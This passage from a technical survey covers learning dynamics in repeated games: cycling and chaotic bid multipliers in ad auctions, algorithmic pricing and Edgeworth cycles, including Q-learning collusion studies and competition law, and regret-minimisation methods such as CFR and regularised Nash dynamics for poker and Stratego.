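| 6 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 6.30 |

With small steps, the multipliers settle at 2. With *h* = 1.1, they overshoot and approach a cycle alternating between about 1 and 3. For step sizes of about 1.61 or more, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that some path repeats every three rounds. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, this proves chaos in this market.

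But the result depends on some unlikely conditions. Both bidders must start with exactly the same multiplier. Otherwise, as in continuous time, the gap between their multipliers keeps growing while each wins its favourite item. A multiplier of 0.03 also means bidding 3% of an item's value, and a bidder with a return target never gains by bidding below its values in a second-price auction. The chaos disappears if the programs keep their multipliers at 1 or above. With *h* = 1.7, the multipliers then alternate between 1 and about 5.5. The chaos also disappears if the programs add *hU* to their multipliers instead of multiplying.

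Even a single bidder can behave chaotically when it faces reserve prices. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that, for one set of reserve prices, the additive rule reduces to the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos, but again only for large steps. A developer who saw this behaviour could stop it by making the program adjust more slowly, but this would not work for the three-bidder cycle or the imitation circuit.

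### Why an unsteady multiplier wastes money

In Shapley's game, the players cycled through their strategies with almost no regret, and both earned more than at equilibrium. Bidders with budgets or return targets are worse off, because continual changes in their multipliers cause regret.

For example, a bidder might have a budget of $0.125 per auction and value every item at $1, with the highest rival bid equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. With a steady multiplier of 0.5, the bidder wins half the auctions at an average price of $0.25, which uses up the budget exactly. If its multiplier instead alternates between 0.7 and 0.1, it wins 70% of the auctions in half of the rounds and 10% in the other half, and still spends $0.125 per auction on average. After 1,000 auctions, both bidders have spent about $125, but the steady one has about 500 items and the alternating one about 400.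 The alternating bidder sometimes paid as much as $0.70 for an item, and at other times missed items it could have bought for $0.11.

Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this. They measure regret against the best set of purchases that the bidder could have afforded in hindsight, given what its rivals bid. For a bidder with a budget, let $\mu_t = 1/m_t - 1$, which is 0 when the bidder bids its full values and 1 when it bids half of them. Then

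$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_t-\bar\mu\big)^2\;+\;\mu^*\times(\text{unspent budget})\;-\;\bar v,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_t$, $\mu^*$ is the best fixed level in hindsight, and $\bar v$ is the highest possible value of a single item. The sum is the variance of the bidder's own settings times the number of rounds. If the multiplier keeps cycling, the sum grows in proportion to *T*, and regret grows with it.

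σ describes how smoothly the bidder's earnings depend on its spending. If all the rival bids were $0.50, multipliers of 0.6 and 0.9 would win the same items at the same price, so moving between them would cost nothing. In that case, σ is zero and the inequality gives no information. When prices are spread out, σ is positive, but the bound can still be loose. In the example above, it guarantees a regret of at least about $8, while the actual regret is about $100.

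### Why nobody can promise every bidder low regret

The inequality also works in the other direction. If all the bidders keep to their budgets and have low regret, their multipliers must be nearly steady, and a bidder who bids well below its values can't have much money left over. These are almost the conditions for an equilibrium in fixed multipliers. Yang and colleagues proved that one can extract an approximate equilibrium from the history of such a market with a modest amount of computation.

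If a fast bidding method guaranteed low regret to every bidder, anyone could simulate it on a market whose equilibrium is hard to find, wait for the multipliers to become steady, and read the equilibrium from them. This would solve a PPAD-hard problem quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible.

This argument has a gap because σ may be zero in the hard markets, and low regret would then not force the multipliers to be steady. Yang and colleagues therefore add a small share of auctions in which only two randomly chosen bidders are interested, with values spread evenly from zero to the maximum. This makes σ positive for every bidder but barely changes what anyone spends, and they prove that finding the equilibrium remains hard.

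The final theorem concerns markets with *n* bidders and a number of auctions *T* that grows like some power of *n*. Unless PPAD-hard problems have fast randomised solutions, for every fast bidding method and every ε between 0 and 1 there is a market in which at least one bidder has an expected regret, or an expected overspend, of more than

$$\frac{T}{C\,n^{\varepsilon}},$$

where *C* is a constant. Regret per auction therefore can't be guaranteed to shrink at any appreciable rate, either as the market grows or as the bidders gain experience. A parallel theorem covers return targets. Both hold even if the platform runs all the programs and coordinates their multipliers in each round.

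By comparison, Aggarwal and colleagues describe simple methods that keep a single bidder's regret growing only like the square root of the number of auctions when values and prices come from a fixed distribution. In ordinary games, all learners can have low regret at the same time, even where finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard, because each has a guarantee that holds against any opponent. A bidder with a budget has no such guarantee, since money spent today is not available if better bargains turn up tomorrow.

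The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that one bidder will do badly in some specially built market, but it doesn't establish how common such markets are. The constant *C* also gives little indication of how much money the bidder loses. In the proof for return targets, *C* depends on a series of quantities that only have to be "sufficiently small", so the guaranteed loss could be tiny. The result doesn't apply if the number of auctions is exponential in the number of bidders, because the programs could then find the equilibrium by trial and error and stick to it.

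Simulations by Yang and colleagues suggest that large losses can also occur in simpler markets. The researchers simulated the three-bidder ring, first with budgets and then with return targets. They tested the feedback rule of Paes Leme and colleagues and two versions of online mirror descent, a standard method for a single bidder. The multipliers cycled in every case, and each bidder's regret grew in proportion to the length of the run.

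This happened even with mirror descent steps proportional to 1/√*T*, the step size used in its single-bidder guarantees. Smaller steps slow the cycle, but *T* rounds still cover about √*T* units of continuous time, so longer runs contain more cycles and the variance doesn't shrink.

### What a platform can still promise

Although a platform can't promise each advertiser a good outcome, it can promise something about all of them together. The usual measure is liquid welfare, which counts what each advertiser gets only up to what it could pay:

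$$\text{Liquid welfare}=\sum_i \min\Big\{B_i,\ \frac{1}{\tau_i}\sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}\Big\},$$

where $B_i$ is the advertiser's budget and $\tau_i$ is the value it requires per dollar. An advertiser with a budget of $100 who receives $150 worth of advertising, and requires one dollar of value per dollar spent, adds $100 to the total. The seller's revenue can never exceed liquid welfare.

According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Gaitonde and co-authors proved that if all bidders have budgets and adjust their multipliers by a gradient rule, liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible amount, even if the multipliers don't converge. Lucier and co-authors extended the guarantee to bidders who maximise value under both a budget and a return target. Fikioris and Tardos allowed each bidder to use a different method. If each does as well as its best fixed multiplier would have, bidders with budgets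 reach at least about 41% of the best possible liquid welfare.

Even a market in equilibrium can't guarantee more than half of the best possible liquid welfare. In the two-bidder example, liquid welfare is 4 if each bidder gets its favourite item and 3 if one bidder gets both. If the favourite items were worth 10 instead of 2, the totals would be 20 and 11, and as that value rises, the ratio approaches one half. The guarantee also implies little about how individual bidders fare, since one bidder in the example gets nothing. It is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues, because one advertiser's losses can be another's gains.

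Chaos does not always reduce welfare or revenue. In the two-bidder market with large steps, Anagnostides and colleagues found that average welfare and revenue were the same as when the multipliers settled. But for the single bidder with reserve prices, both were far below their equilibrium level once the dynamics became chaotic.

Aggarwal and colleagues cite a proof by Balseiro and Gur that bidders with budgets converge to a unique equilibrium if their expected spending satisfies a condition called strong monotonicity. Yang and colleagues point out that this condition applies to all the bidders jointly, and that many markets violate it.

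The auction format also matters, but in the opposite way from Overture, where first-price rules produced the sawtooth and second-price rules were supposed to cure it. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that when programs scale all their bids by one multiplier to meet a return target, first-price auctions always converge, again in the smooth limit. The winner pays its own bid, which is $m_i$ times the value, so $U_i$ equals $(1-m_i)$ times the total value won. $U_i$ is negative whenever a winning bidder's multiplier is above 1 and positive whenever it is below 1, so every multiplier ends up at 1, no matter what the rivals do.

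Another simulation used two linked rings of three bidders in auctions where the price was a mixture of the winner's own bid and the second-highest bid. The market settled once the winner's own bid made up about 15% of the price. But scaling every bid by the same factor isn't generally the best way to bid in a first-price auction, and a program free to treat each auction differently might not settle.

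Where convergence isn't assured, Yang and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor how much each multiplier fluctuates. A platform that supplies the bidding program already has this number, while calculating regret requires working out what the advertiser could have bought instead. A large fluctuation is a warning sign, but a steady multiplier may still be at the wrong level. For example, a bidder that always bids 30% of its values and leaves half its budget unspent has no variance but high regret. It also makes sense to measure fluctuation within a single budget period, because if the budget resets daily, the best multiplier may well differ between a quiet Sunday and a busy Monday.

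Such monitoring would also help show how much of this theory applies in practice. The three papers' findings on cycles, chaos and regret come from proofs and simulated markets, so they show what these programs can do but not how often they do it when bidding for real advertisers.

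## Pricing programs that undercut each other

Many sellers set their prices with programs similar to automated bidders. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015. By 2021, more than 130 companies sold pricing software. A common rule is to charge slightly less than the cheapest rival. When several sellers follow it, prices can fall to cost, settle at a high level or cycle.

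### Two sellers with limited stock

In an invented example, two sellers have no costs and can each serve up to 80 buyers. There are 100 buyers, each willing to pay up to $10. The cheaper seller serves 80 of them and the other serves the remaining 20. If their prices are equal, each serves 50.

No pair of fixed prices is stable. A seller can always earn $200 by charging $10 to the 20 buyers its rival can't serve. If both charge the same price above $2.50, either can cut its price by a cent and serve 80 buyers instead of 50. If both charge $2.50 or less, either earns more by moving to $10. If the prices differ by more than a cent, the cheaper seller can raise its price and still serve 80. If they differ by exactly a cent, the more expensive seller gains by undercutting its rival or, when prices are low, by moving to $10.

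The sellers can still reach an equilibrium by randomising. Let *F*(*p*) be the probability that the rival charges less than *p*. A seller charging *p* serves 80 buyers if the rival is dearer and 20 if the rival is cheaper. At the top price of $10, the rival is almost certainly cheaper, so the seller earns $200. Every other price in the mix must earn the same:

$$p\,\big[80\,(1-F(p))+20\,F(p)\big]=200,\qquad\text{so}\qquad F(p)=\frac{80-200/p}{60}.$$

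This probability is zero at $2.50 and one at $10, so the sellers choose prices between those two. Each earns $200 per round on average. All 100 buyers are served and pay $400 in total, or $4 each on average.

Suppose the sellers take turns, and each picks the price that earns the most against the rival's current one. They start near $10 and repeatedly undercut each other by a cent. At about $2.50, undercutting no longer earns more than $200, so one seller goes back to $10. The other then prices just below $10, and the undercutting starts again. Because every cut is the same size, prices stay at each level between $10 and $2.50 for the same time, and buyers pay about $6.25 on average.

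| | Average price paid | Each seller's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | $4.00 | $200 |
| Undercutting cycle | $6.25 | $312.50 |
| Both sellers fixed at $10 | $10.00 | $500 |

Buyers pay 56% more in the cycle than in equilibrium, although the sellers, the buyers and the range of prices are the same. The average price also depends on how the programs undercut. If each cut were 1% of the price instead of one cent, prices would fall quickly at first and more slowly near the bottom, and the average would be about $5.41.

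Measuring regret would not reveal the difference. Against a rival whose prices are spread evenly from $2.50 to $10, the best fixed price is $6.25, which earns $312.50 per round. Each seller earns the same in the cycle, so neither has any appreciable regret. As in Shapley's game, both players earn more in the cycle than at equilibrium, but here the extra profit comes from the buyers.

### Edgeworth cycles as equilibria

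Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who studied sellers with limited capacity. Maskin and Tirole showed in 1988 that such cycles can be an equilibrium even without capacity limits, if sellers take turns and care about future profits. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) uses their model to test learning programs.

Two sellers offer the same product, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. They take turns setting prices, so each price stays in force while the rival responds, and a seller's next price depends only on the rival's current one. If the sellers set prices simultaneously and only once, there would be a pure equilibrium with both prices at cost or one step above it. When they take turns and are patient enough, there are two other kinds of equilibrium.

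In a focal-price equilibrium, both sellers hold a fixed high price. Each expects its rival to undercut any price cut but not follow any increase, so neither changes its price. In an Edgeworth-cycle equilibrium, the sellers undercut each other until further cuts cost too much. Both then want the price to go back up, but the first to raise its price loses its customers for a turn. Each therefore randomises between waiting and raising its price sharply. The bid cycles in keyword auctions follow much the same logic in reverse.

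A cycle in prices therefore doesn't prove that a game lacks a pure equilibrium. It doesn't prove that competition is unusually weak either, because even the most competitive cycle that Maskin and Tirole found gives sellers high profits. In Klein's version of the model, demand falls in a straight line from all customers at a price of 0 to none at a price of 1. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per period. When prices can change in very small steps, the most competitive cycle gives each seller about 0.083, or two thirds of that. Klein uses this cycle, rather than pricing at cost, as the benchmark for competition.

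### What Q-learning programs learn to charge

Klein tested whether programs that know nothing about the market would find such equilibria. He used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation. Here, the situation is the rival's current price *r* and the action is the seller's own new price *p*. After the rival has responded with a price *r*′, the program updates one entry of the table:

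$$Q(p,r)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(p,r)+\alpha\Big[\pi(p,r)+\delta\,\pi(p,r')+\delta^2\max_{p'}Q(p',r')\Big].$$

The bracket is the sum of the profit now, the profit after the rival's response, and the highest estimated value of the program's next move. The discount factor δ, which Klein set to 0.95, reduces the weight of later profits. The learning rate α was 0.3, so an entry of 1.0 rises to 1.3 when the new estimate is 2.0.

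The program usually picks the price with the highest value in the table, but sometimes picks one at random to learn more. The probability of a random pick fell from 100% at the start to 0.1% halfway through and almost zero at the end. Klein ran 1,000 simulations of two such programs competing.

With seven possible prices, 667 of the 1,000 runs had reached an equilibrium with a fixed price and profits above the competitive benchmark after 500,000 periods. In 241 of these, both sellers charged the monopoly price. In most of the remaining runs, prices fell gradually and then rose sharply.

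Klein then forced one program in each of the 241 monopoly-price runs to cut its price. The rival responded with further cuts, and the first program lost more in the price war than it had gained from its first cut. The price jumped back to the monopoly level within a few periods. The punishment was thus a single Edgeworth cycle, even though prices in these runs were normally constant.

With 25 possible prices, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium. Their prices cycled, and their average profits stayed above the benchmark. Q-learning picks a definite price in each situation, so it can't learn the randomised waiting at the bottom of Maskin and Tirole's cycle. In each run, the same seller always raised its price first. The other seller benefited from the increase without having to go first, and earned about as much as under a shared monopoly, or more. This second seller was also playing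 a best response, while the one that raised its price first could have done better.

When the programs gave little weight to future profits (a low δ), they consistently learned an equilibrium of the one-off game. Raising δ increased their profits, until it came so close to 1 that learning broke down.

Later work with the same model confirms that similar average prices can come from quite different outcomes. Siegieda (2026) varied how many past periods the programs could remember and found three groups of results: monopoly prices, other fixed prices above the competitive level, and incomplete Edgeworth cycles that also had high averages. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero added uncertainty to the market. The programs could still settle on fixed prices or a cycle when the uncertainty was small, but only price wars remained when it was large.

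Uncertainty doesn't always have this effect. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025), demand changed, but the programs had information about it. Patient programs charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak. An investigator who searched only for cycles would miss this behaviour, which can cost buyers more than cycles do.

A serious objection to all these experiments is the time they take. 500,000 periods last almost a year at one turn a minute, and 57 years at one turn an hour. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this research, argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. Klein suggests that firms could train the programs in a simulated market first. But Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which high prices broke down when programs moved from the training environment to a different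 market.

### Programs that keep exploring

Klein's programs had almost stopped exploring by the end, so their cycles came from pricing rules they had already learned. In a changing market, a firm may want its program to keep exploring. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, studied programs that explore at a constant rate, though these programs choose routes rather than prices.

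Each driver can take one of two ordinary routes or a shortcut that uses parts of both. If half the drivers take each ordinary route, every trip takes 1.5 units of time. A single driver could cut that to 1 by taking the shortcut, so drivers are tempted to switch. Once everyone has switched, every trip takes 2 units, and no single driver can save time by changing routes. This is a pure equilibrium, and it resembles a price war in which sellers' price cuts leave them all worse off.

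The programs sometimes settled at this equilibrium, but under other settings they cycled, with traffic suddenly moving towards the ordinary routes and then gradually returning to the shortcut. The programs had no memory of other drivers' moves, so they could not have learned to punish anyone. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to delays in learning. Under ordinary Q-learning, a program updates its estimate only for the route it has just taken, so its estimates for the other routes go out of date.

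When the programs could also learn about the routes they had not taken, cycles with lower average costs than at equilibrium appeared if every program learned quickly from its own trips and slowly about the other routes. However, any one driver could do better by making their program learn more slowly from its own trips and faster about the other routes. When each designer chose these settings separately, the programs ended up with different settings and most of the gains disappeared.

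The same may be true of pricing. Experiments often give every seller the same program, but competing firms have reasons to adjust theirs. Firms that buy the same software and don't change its settings resemble the sellers in these experiments more closely.

### Deep learning and capacity limits

Q-learning with a table becomes impractical when there are many prices and situations. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns about one price to similar ones. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several such methods with ordinary Q-learning. They classified 94% to 100% of runs as collusive, depending on the method, in one market where each seller could serve at most 60% of the potential buyers.

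These percentages overstate how often the programs colluded, because Deng and colleagues took a price of 0 as the equilibrium, which it isn't under their demand rule. If one seller charges 0, it can't serve everybody, and the other can charge 0.20 and still sell to a fifth of the buyers. In equilibrium the sellers would have to randomise, as in the $10 example. A similar calculation gives prices between about 0.07 and 0.20, with an average of about 0.10. The study counted a run as collusive if the two sellers' prices were close together and averaged more than 0.025, so two sellers playing the equilibrium mix would have met that definition.

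Deep Q-networks, the neural-network version of Q-learning, charged average prices of roughly 0.15 to 0.20 in this market, above the equilibrium average but far below the monopoly price of 0.5. Ordinary Q-learning led to higher prices than deep Q-networks did. Deng and colleagues calculated these averages over the last 10,000 periods, so a steady price and a small cycle around it would look the same.

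In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) changed the rule so that the higher-priced seller sells nothing, even when the cheaper one has run out of stock. This makes a price of 0 a pure equilibrium, but the higher-priced seller can no longer serve leftover buyers, which is the feature that makes capacity limits interesting. Across the markets in this study, deep learners generally priced closer to equilibrium than ordinary Q-learning did. High prices were even less likely when two different deep-learning methods competed.

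In *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria*, Graf, Zobernig and colleagues (2021) tested another deep-learning method in auctions where firms offer prices for a given demand. When the firms had limited capacity, whether the programs converged depended critically on the learning rates, memory and data scaling that the researchers chose.

Simpler programs can be more predictable. Bichler and colleagues studied programs that learn only from the profit each price has brought in. They proved that an important group of these programs end up at or right next to equilibrium prices in several standard markets without capacity limits. Programs in this group almost never choose a price whose average profit has been clearly lower than another's. In the proof, the researchers discard every price that could not be a best response, then repeatedly discard prices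 that are no longer best responses to those that remain. In these markets, this leaves only the equilibrium and its neighbours.

The same procedure is much less useful in the $10 example. It removes prices below $2.50, but every price between $2.50 and $10 is the best response to another price in that range. The theorem would therefore not determine whether the programs randomise, cycle or do something else within that range.

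In simulations, Bichler and colleagues found lasting high prices only when all the sellers used the same version of Q-learning or of a method called UCB, which tries whichever price still has the highest potential profit. According to Klein, earlier work on UCB explains why: identical programs tend to test the same prices at the same time, so they don't learn that undercutting would be profitable. The effect on prices was much weaker with more than three sellers, and prices quickly reached equilibrium when the sellers used different methods.

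### Amazon sellers and German petrol stations

The programs that sellers use on Amazon are often simpler than these. A seller sets a minimum price and an amount by which to undercut rivals. Once the price reaches the minimum, some programs keep it there, while others raise it again, which their makers call resetting. Sellers can also schedule a reset for the early morning, when few people are shopping and a high price loses few sales.

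Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* measures the effect of both kinds by comparing prices before and after sellers adopted them. Sellers who started to use repricing software cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. If these two average effects occurred in the same market, market prices would end up less than 1% higher than before sellers adopted the software.

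Prices on these markets resemble an Edgeworth cycle, but a model in which sellers choose a preset rule and leave the software to carry it out fits them better than Maskin and Tirole's. This model predicts that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price. The $10 example shows why a preset rule can lead to such high prices. If one seller's software always undercuts by a cent, the other seller can jump back to $10 whenever the price reaches $8, instead of waiting for it to fall to $2.50. The average price is then about $9.

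This is a prediction about what could happen if more sellers adopted such rules. Cycling was relatively rare in Musolff's data, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller with repricing software. It was also a convenience sample, so it may not represent the whole marketplace.

Evidence from German petrol stations concerns margins rather than cycles. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices between 2016 and 2019. According to Klein, their 2020 paper found that adopting the software raised margins at stations with competitors. When two competing stations had both adopted it, margins were 28% higher on average. The paper corrected for the possibility that stations adopted software because their markets were already changing.

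Margins rose gradually, which is consistent with programs learning to keep prices high. But Assad and co-authors could not observe how the software set prices, and petrol prices in many markets already followed Edgeworth cycles. The higher margins could reflect steadier prices, cycles at a higher price level or smaller price cuts.

More recent evidence suggests that advertising can change the result. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers who use learning programs for both prices and advertising. In its data, the use of algorithms raised prices less, or lowered them more, when consumers found it harder to compare offers. Programs that cooperate can also help buyers, for instance if lower advertising costs lead to lower prices.

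### Cycling without an agreement

US and EU competition law focuses mainly on how firms came to charge a high price. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which include some looser forms of coordination. Under either rule, a firm may generally watch its rivals' public prices and respond on its own. If two sellers independently choose pricing programs that begin to cycle, the cycle alone doesn't break these rules.

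Klein explains why the law developed this way. Collusion between people involves communication, a shared way of behaving and higher prices. Investigators can find messages, but they can't observe what managers intend, and higher prices may have innocent causes such as rising costs. With learning programs, there may be no communication to find.

Shared software raises a different problem, because competitors may pass confidential information through it. This was central to US litigation over RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, and to Gibson v. Cendyn, a case about hotel prices. A commentary in The Sling, a competition-policy publication, argues that these cases don't seem to apply to repricing on Amazon, because sellers there don't obviously share sensitive information. It also notes that repricing companies openly promise to "avoid price wars". Some US states have begun to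 regulate pricing algorithms, especially those that competitors use jointly, according to Bichler and colleagues.

Some legal scholars think the focus on collusion is too narrow. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that a single firm with a better program can raise prices in a competitive market. Klein describes a model by Brown and MacKay that shows how. If one firm can change its price much faster than another, the slower firm knows that the faster one will answer any cut, so it has less to gain from cutting. Both firms then charge more, without any agreement or punishment.

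Whether cycling harms buyers depends on what would happen without it. In the $10 example, the cycle is worse for buyers than the equilibrium mix but better than a steady price of $10. Buyers who can wait may pay much less than the average price by buying near the bottom of the cycle. On Amazon, a ban on repricing software would stop the resets but might undo the price cuts that came with the software. These are reasons to regulate particular pricing rules rather than all pricing programs.

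Klein considers two such restrictions. One would require firms to set prices at exactly the same time, without responding to past prices. This would stop collusion in his model and remove the turn-taking from the $10 example. But the only equilibrium in that example would then be random, and earlier sections showed that programs may keep circling such an equilibrium even when they move simultaneously. The other restriction would prohibit programs from using competitors' prices. This would also stop collusion in Klein's model, but the UCB experiments show that programs can reach high prices without using that information.

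Investigators can also test a program directly, which they can't do with a manager's intentions. Klein's forced price cut shows whether a program punishes its rivals. It could miss a preset rule that raises the price once it reaches a minimum, because the program follows that rule whether or not anyone has deviated. Finding the rule would require undercutting the program step by step and recording where its price jumps. Bramante (2024) used a custom-built repricing program to study commercial ones on a live marketplace, which shows that outsiders can run experiments of this general kind.

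## Stratego and poker: training a policy that randomises well

Poker players can't see each other's cards, unlike sellers on Amazon, who can see their rivals' prices. In Stratego, a board game that resembles military chess, neither player knows which of the other's pieces are strong. Any regular habit puts a player at a disadvantage in such games because it helps the opponent work out what is hidden. With two players, both games are zero-sum, so the average strategies of no-regret learners approach an equilibrium. But it is hard to find a good policy in a game too large to write down.

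### How often to bluff

In a very small betting game, Bettor and Caller each put one coin in the pot. Bettor draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and doesn't show it to Caller. Bettor can then check or bet one more coin. If Bettor checks, they turn over the card, and Bettor takes the pot if it is high, or Caller if it is low. If Bettor bets, Caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a coin. After a call, they turn over the card and the same rule decides who takes the pot. The table lists what Bettor wins or loses overall.

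| Bettor's card | Bettor checks | Bettor bets, Caller folds | Bettor bets, Caller calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| **Low** | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Bettor loses nothing by always betting a high card, so the remaining choice is how often to bluff with a low one. If Bettor never bluffs, Caller should fold to every bet. But then Bettor should bluff every time, in which case Caller should always call, and Bettor should stop bluffing.

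Let *b* be the probability that Bettor bets a low card. For every bet with a high card there are then *b* bluffs. Folding costs Caller one coin, while calling wins two against a bluff and loses two against a high card. The two choices are equally good when

$$\frac{2b-2}{1+b}=-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\tfrac13 .$$

Bettor should therefore bluff with a third of the low cards, which makes a quarter of all bets bluffs. Caller should call two thirds of the time, because a bluff then loses one coin on average, the same as checking.

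Bettor earns a third of a coin per hand at this equilibrium, compared with nothing if Caller knows that Bettor always bluffs or never does. The profit comes from the high cards, which earn 5/3 coins instead of 1 because Caller has to call so often, while the bluffs do no better than checking.

If Caller could see the card, Bettor would have no reason to bluff and the game would have a pure equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) points out that players don't need to randomise in any two-player zero-sum game where they take turns and see everything. When the card is hidden, the value of a bet with a high card depends on what Bettor would have done with a low one. A program therefore can't work out each decision separately, as it largely can in chess.

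### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A full poker game has a frequency like *b* for every decision point, which is defined by everything the player knows when it has to act, such as its own cards and the bets so far. The number of complete plans for the game grows exponentially with the number of decision points, so running a no-regret learner that treats each plan as a single choice is impractical. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and co-authors introduced in 2007, instead keeps a separate record of regret at each decision point.

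After each round of self-play, CFR compares the value *q* of each action with the value *v* of the player's current mix. It adds up the differences and plays each action in proportion to its positive total, the formula that *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also starts from:

$$R_T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t(I)\,\big[q_t(I,a)-v_t(I)\big],\qquad \pi_{T+1}(a\mid I)=\frac{\max(0,R_T(I,a))}{\sum_{a'}\max(0,R_T(I,a'))}.$$

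*I* is the decision point. If no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability. The weight $w_t(I)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent's play would allow the game to reach *I* if the player always chose the actions leading there, which is why the regret is called counterfactual.

If both players in the betting game start by choosing each action half the time, then with a low card a bluff is worth −0.5 and a check −1, so the mix is worth −0.75. The low card has a weight of one half, so the regret is +0.125 for bluffing and −0.125 for checking, and Bettor always bluffs in the second round. Caller always calls in that round, so checking would have saved a coin. This raises the total regret for checking to 0.375, and Bettor bluffs a quarter of the time in the third round. The bluffing frequency then drops to zero for six rounds, jumps to 57% in the tenth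 and reaches 100% in the eleventh.

Poker should be played with the average policy that CFR outputs, not the current policy. The average approaches the equilibrium frequency of one third. In a long game, it must be weighted so that each past policy counts for more at decision points that its own earlier moves made likely.

Libratus and DeepStack, which beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em, grew out of this work, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In its basic form, CFR needs a table with an entry for every action at every decision point. Perolat and colleagues report that compressed tables have handled games with up to 10¹⁴ decision points, but Stratego is more than a hundred orders of magnitude larger.

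A neural network can replace the table, but this brings back the problem of averaging. Perolat and colleagues point out that storing every past network takes a lot of memory, while training another network to imitate the average introduces errors. Averaging the networks' weights is easy, but the resulting policy differs from the average policy and lacks its guarantee.

Weight averages can still be useful. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. The program consistently played better with a running average of its weights than with the latest weights.

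### Regularised Nash dynamics

A method whose current policy converges avoids the problem. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, first proved that the circling in matching pennies also occurs in larger zero-sum games with hidden information. If some equilibrium gives every action positive probability, continuous "follow the regularised leader" keeps returning close to where it started. They then changed the payoffs to stop the circling. The resulting method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps:

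1. Make each player pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy.
2. Let the players learn in this changed game until play settles.
3. Use the policies they settled on as the new reference.

If π is a player's policy, ρ its reference policy and κ the strength of the penalty, the changed payoff is

$$r_i(a_i,a_{-i})-\kappa\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\kappa\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}.$$

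A player loses reward when it picks an action that its current policy uses more often than its reference policy does. The opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

In matching pennies, let *u* and *v* be the log-odds that Even and Odd show heads, and $u_\rho$ and $v_\rho$ the log-odds in their reference policies. In continuous time, the changed payoffs give

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2(2y-1)-\kappa(u-u_\rho),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-2(2x-1)-\kappa(v-v_\rho).$$

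Without the κ terms, these are the equations that carried the players around a closed loop. The κ terms pull each player towards its reference, and the pull grows with the player's distance from it. If both references are an even mix, the κ terms always increase the product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*), which the other terms leave unchanged, so the players spiral in towards one half. With κ = 0.2, each lap near the equilibrium ends at about 28% of its starting distance from the equilibrium.

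An even mix is a convenient reference only because it is the equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues (2022) illustrate the method with a much worse reference, in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. Play settles where the pull towards this reference cancels the incentive from the original game, and at that point the players are still far from showing heads half the time. The first row below matches their figures, and the other rows follow from the same equations.

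| Repetition | Reference: Even, Odd (heads) | Play settles at: Even, Odd (heads) | Total exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9%, 99.9% | 89.7%, 26.3% | 1.27 |
| 2 | 89.7%, 26.3% | 47.2%, 38.6% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 47.2%, 38.6% | 47.7%, 50.1% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 47.7%, 50.1% | 49.9%, 50.5% | 0.01 |

The bias disappears because the pull is zero at the reference. Play can settle there only if neither player has an incentive to change strategy in the original game, which in matching pennies happens only when both players mix evenly. Perolat and colleagues proved in 2020 that in zero-sum games each new reference is closer to the equilibrium than the last.

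A stronger penalty makes play settle faster but closer to the reference, so the method may need more repetitions. *Magnetic mirror descent*, a related method, keeps the reference fixed instead, and according to *NashDreamer* (2026) its exploitability then levels off above zero. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that gradually reducing the penalty also removes the bias towards the reference. In negotiation games, researchers have used human play as the reference, for reasons a later section explains.

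### DeepNash

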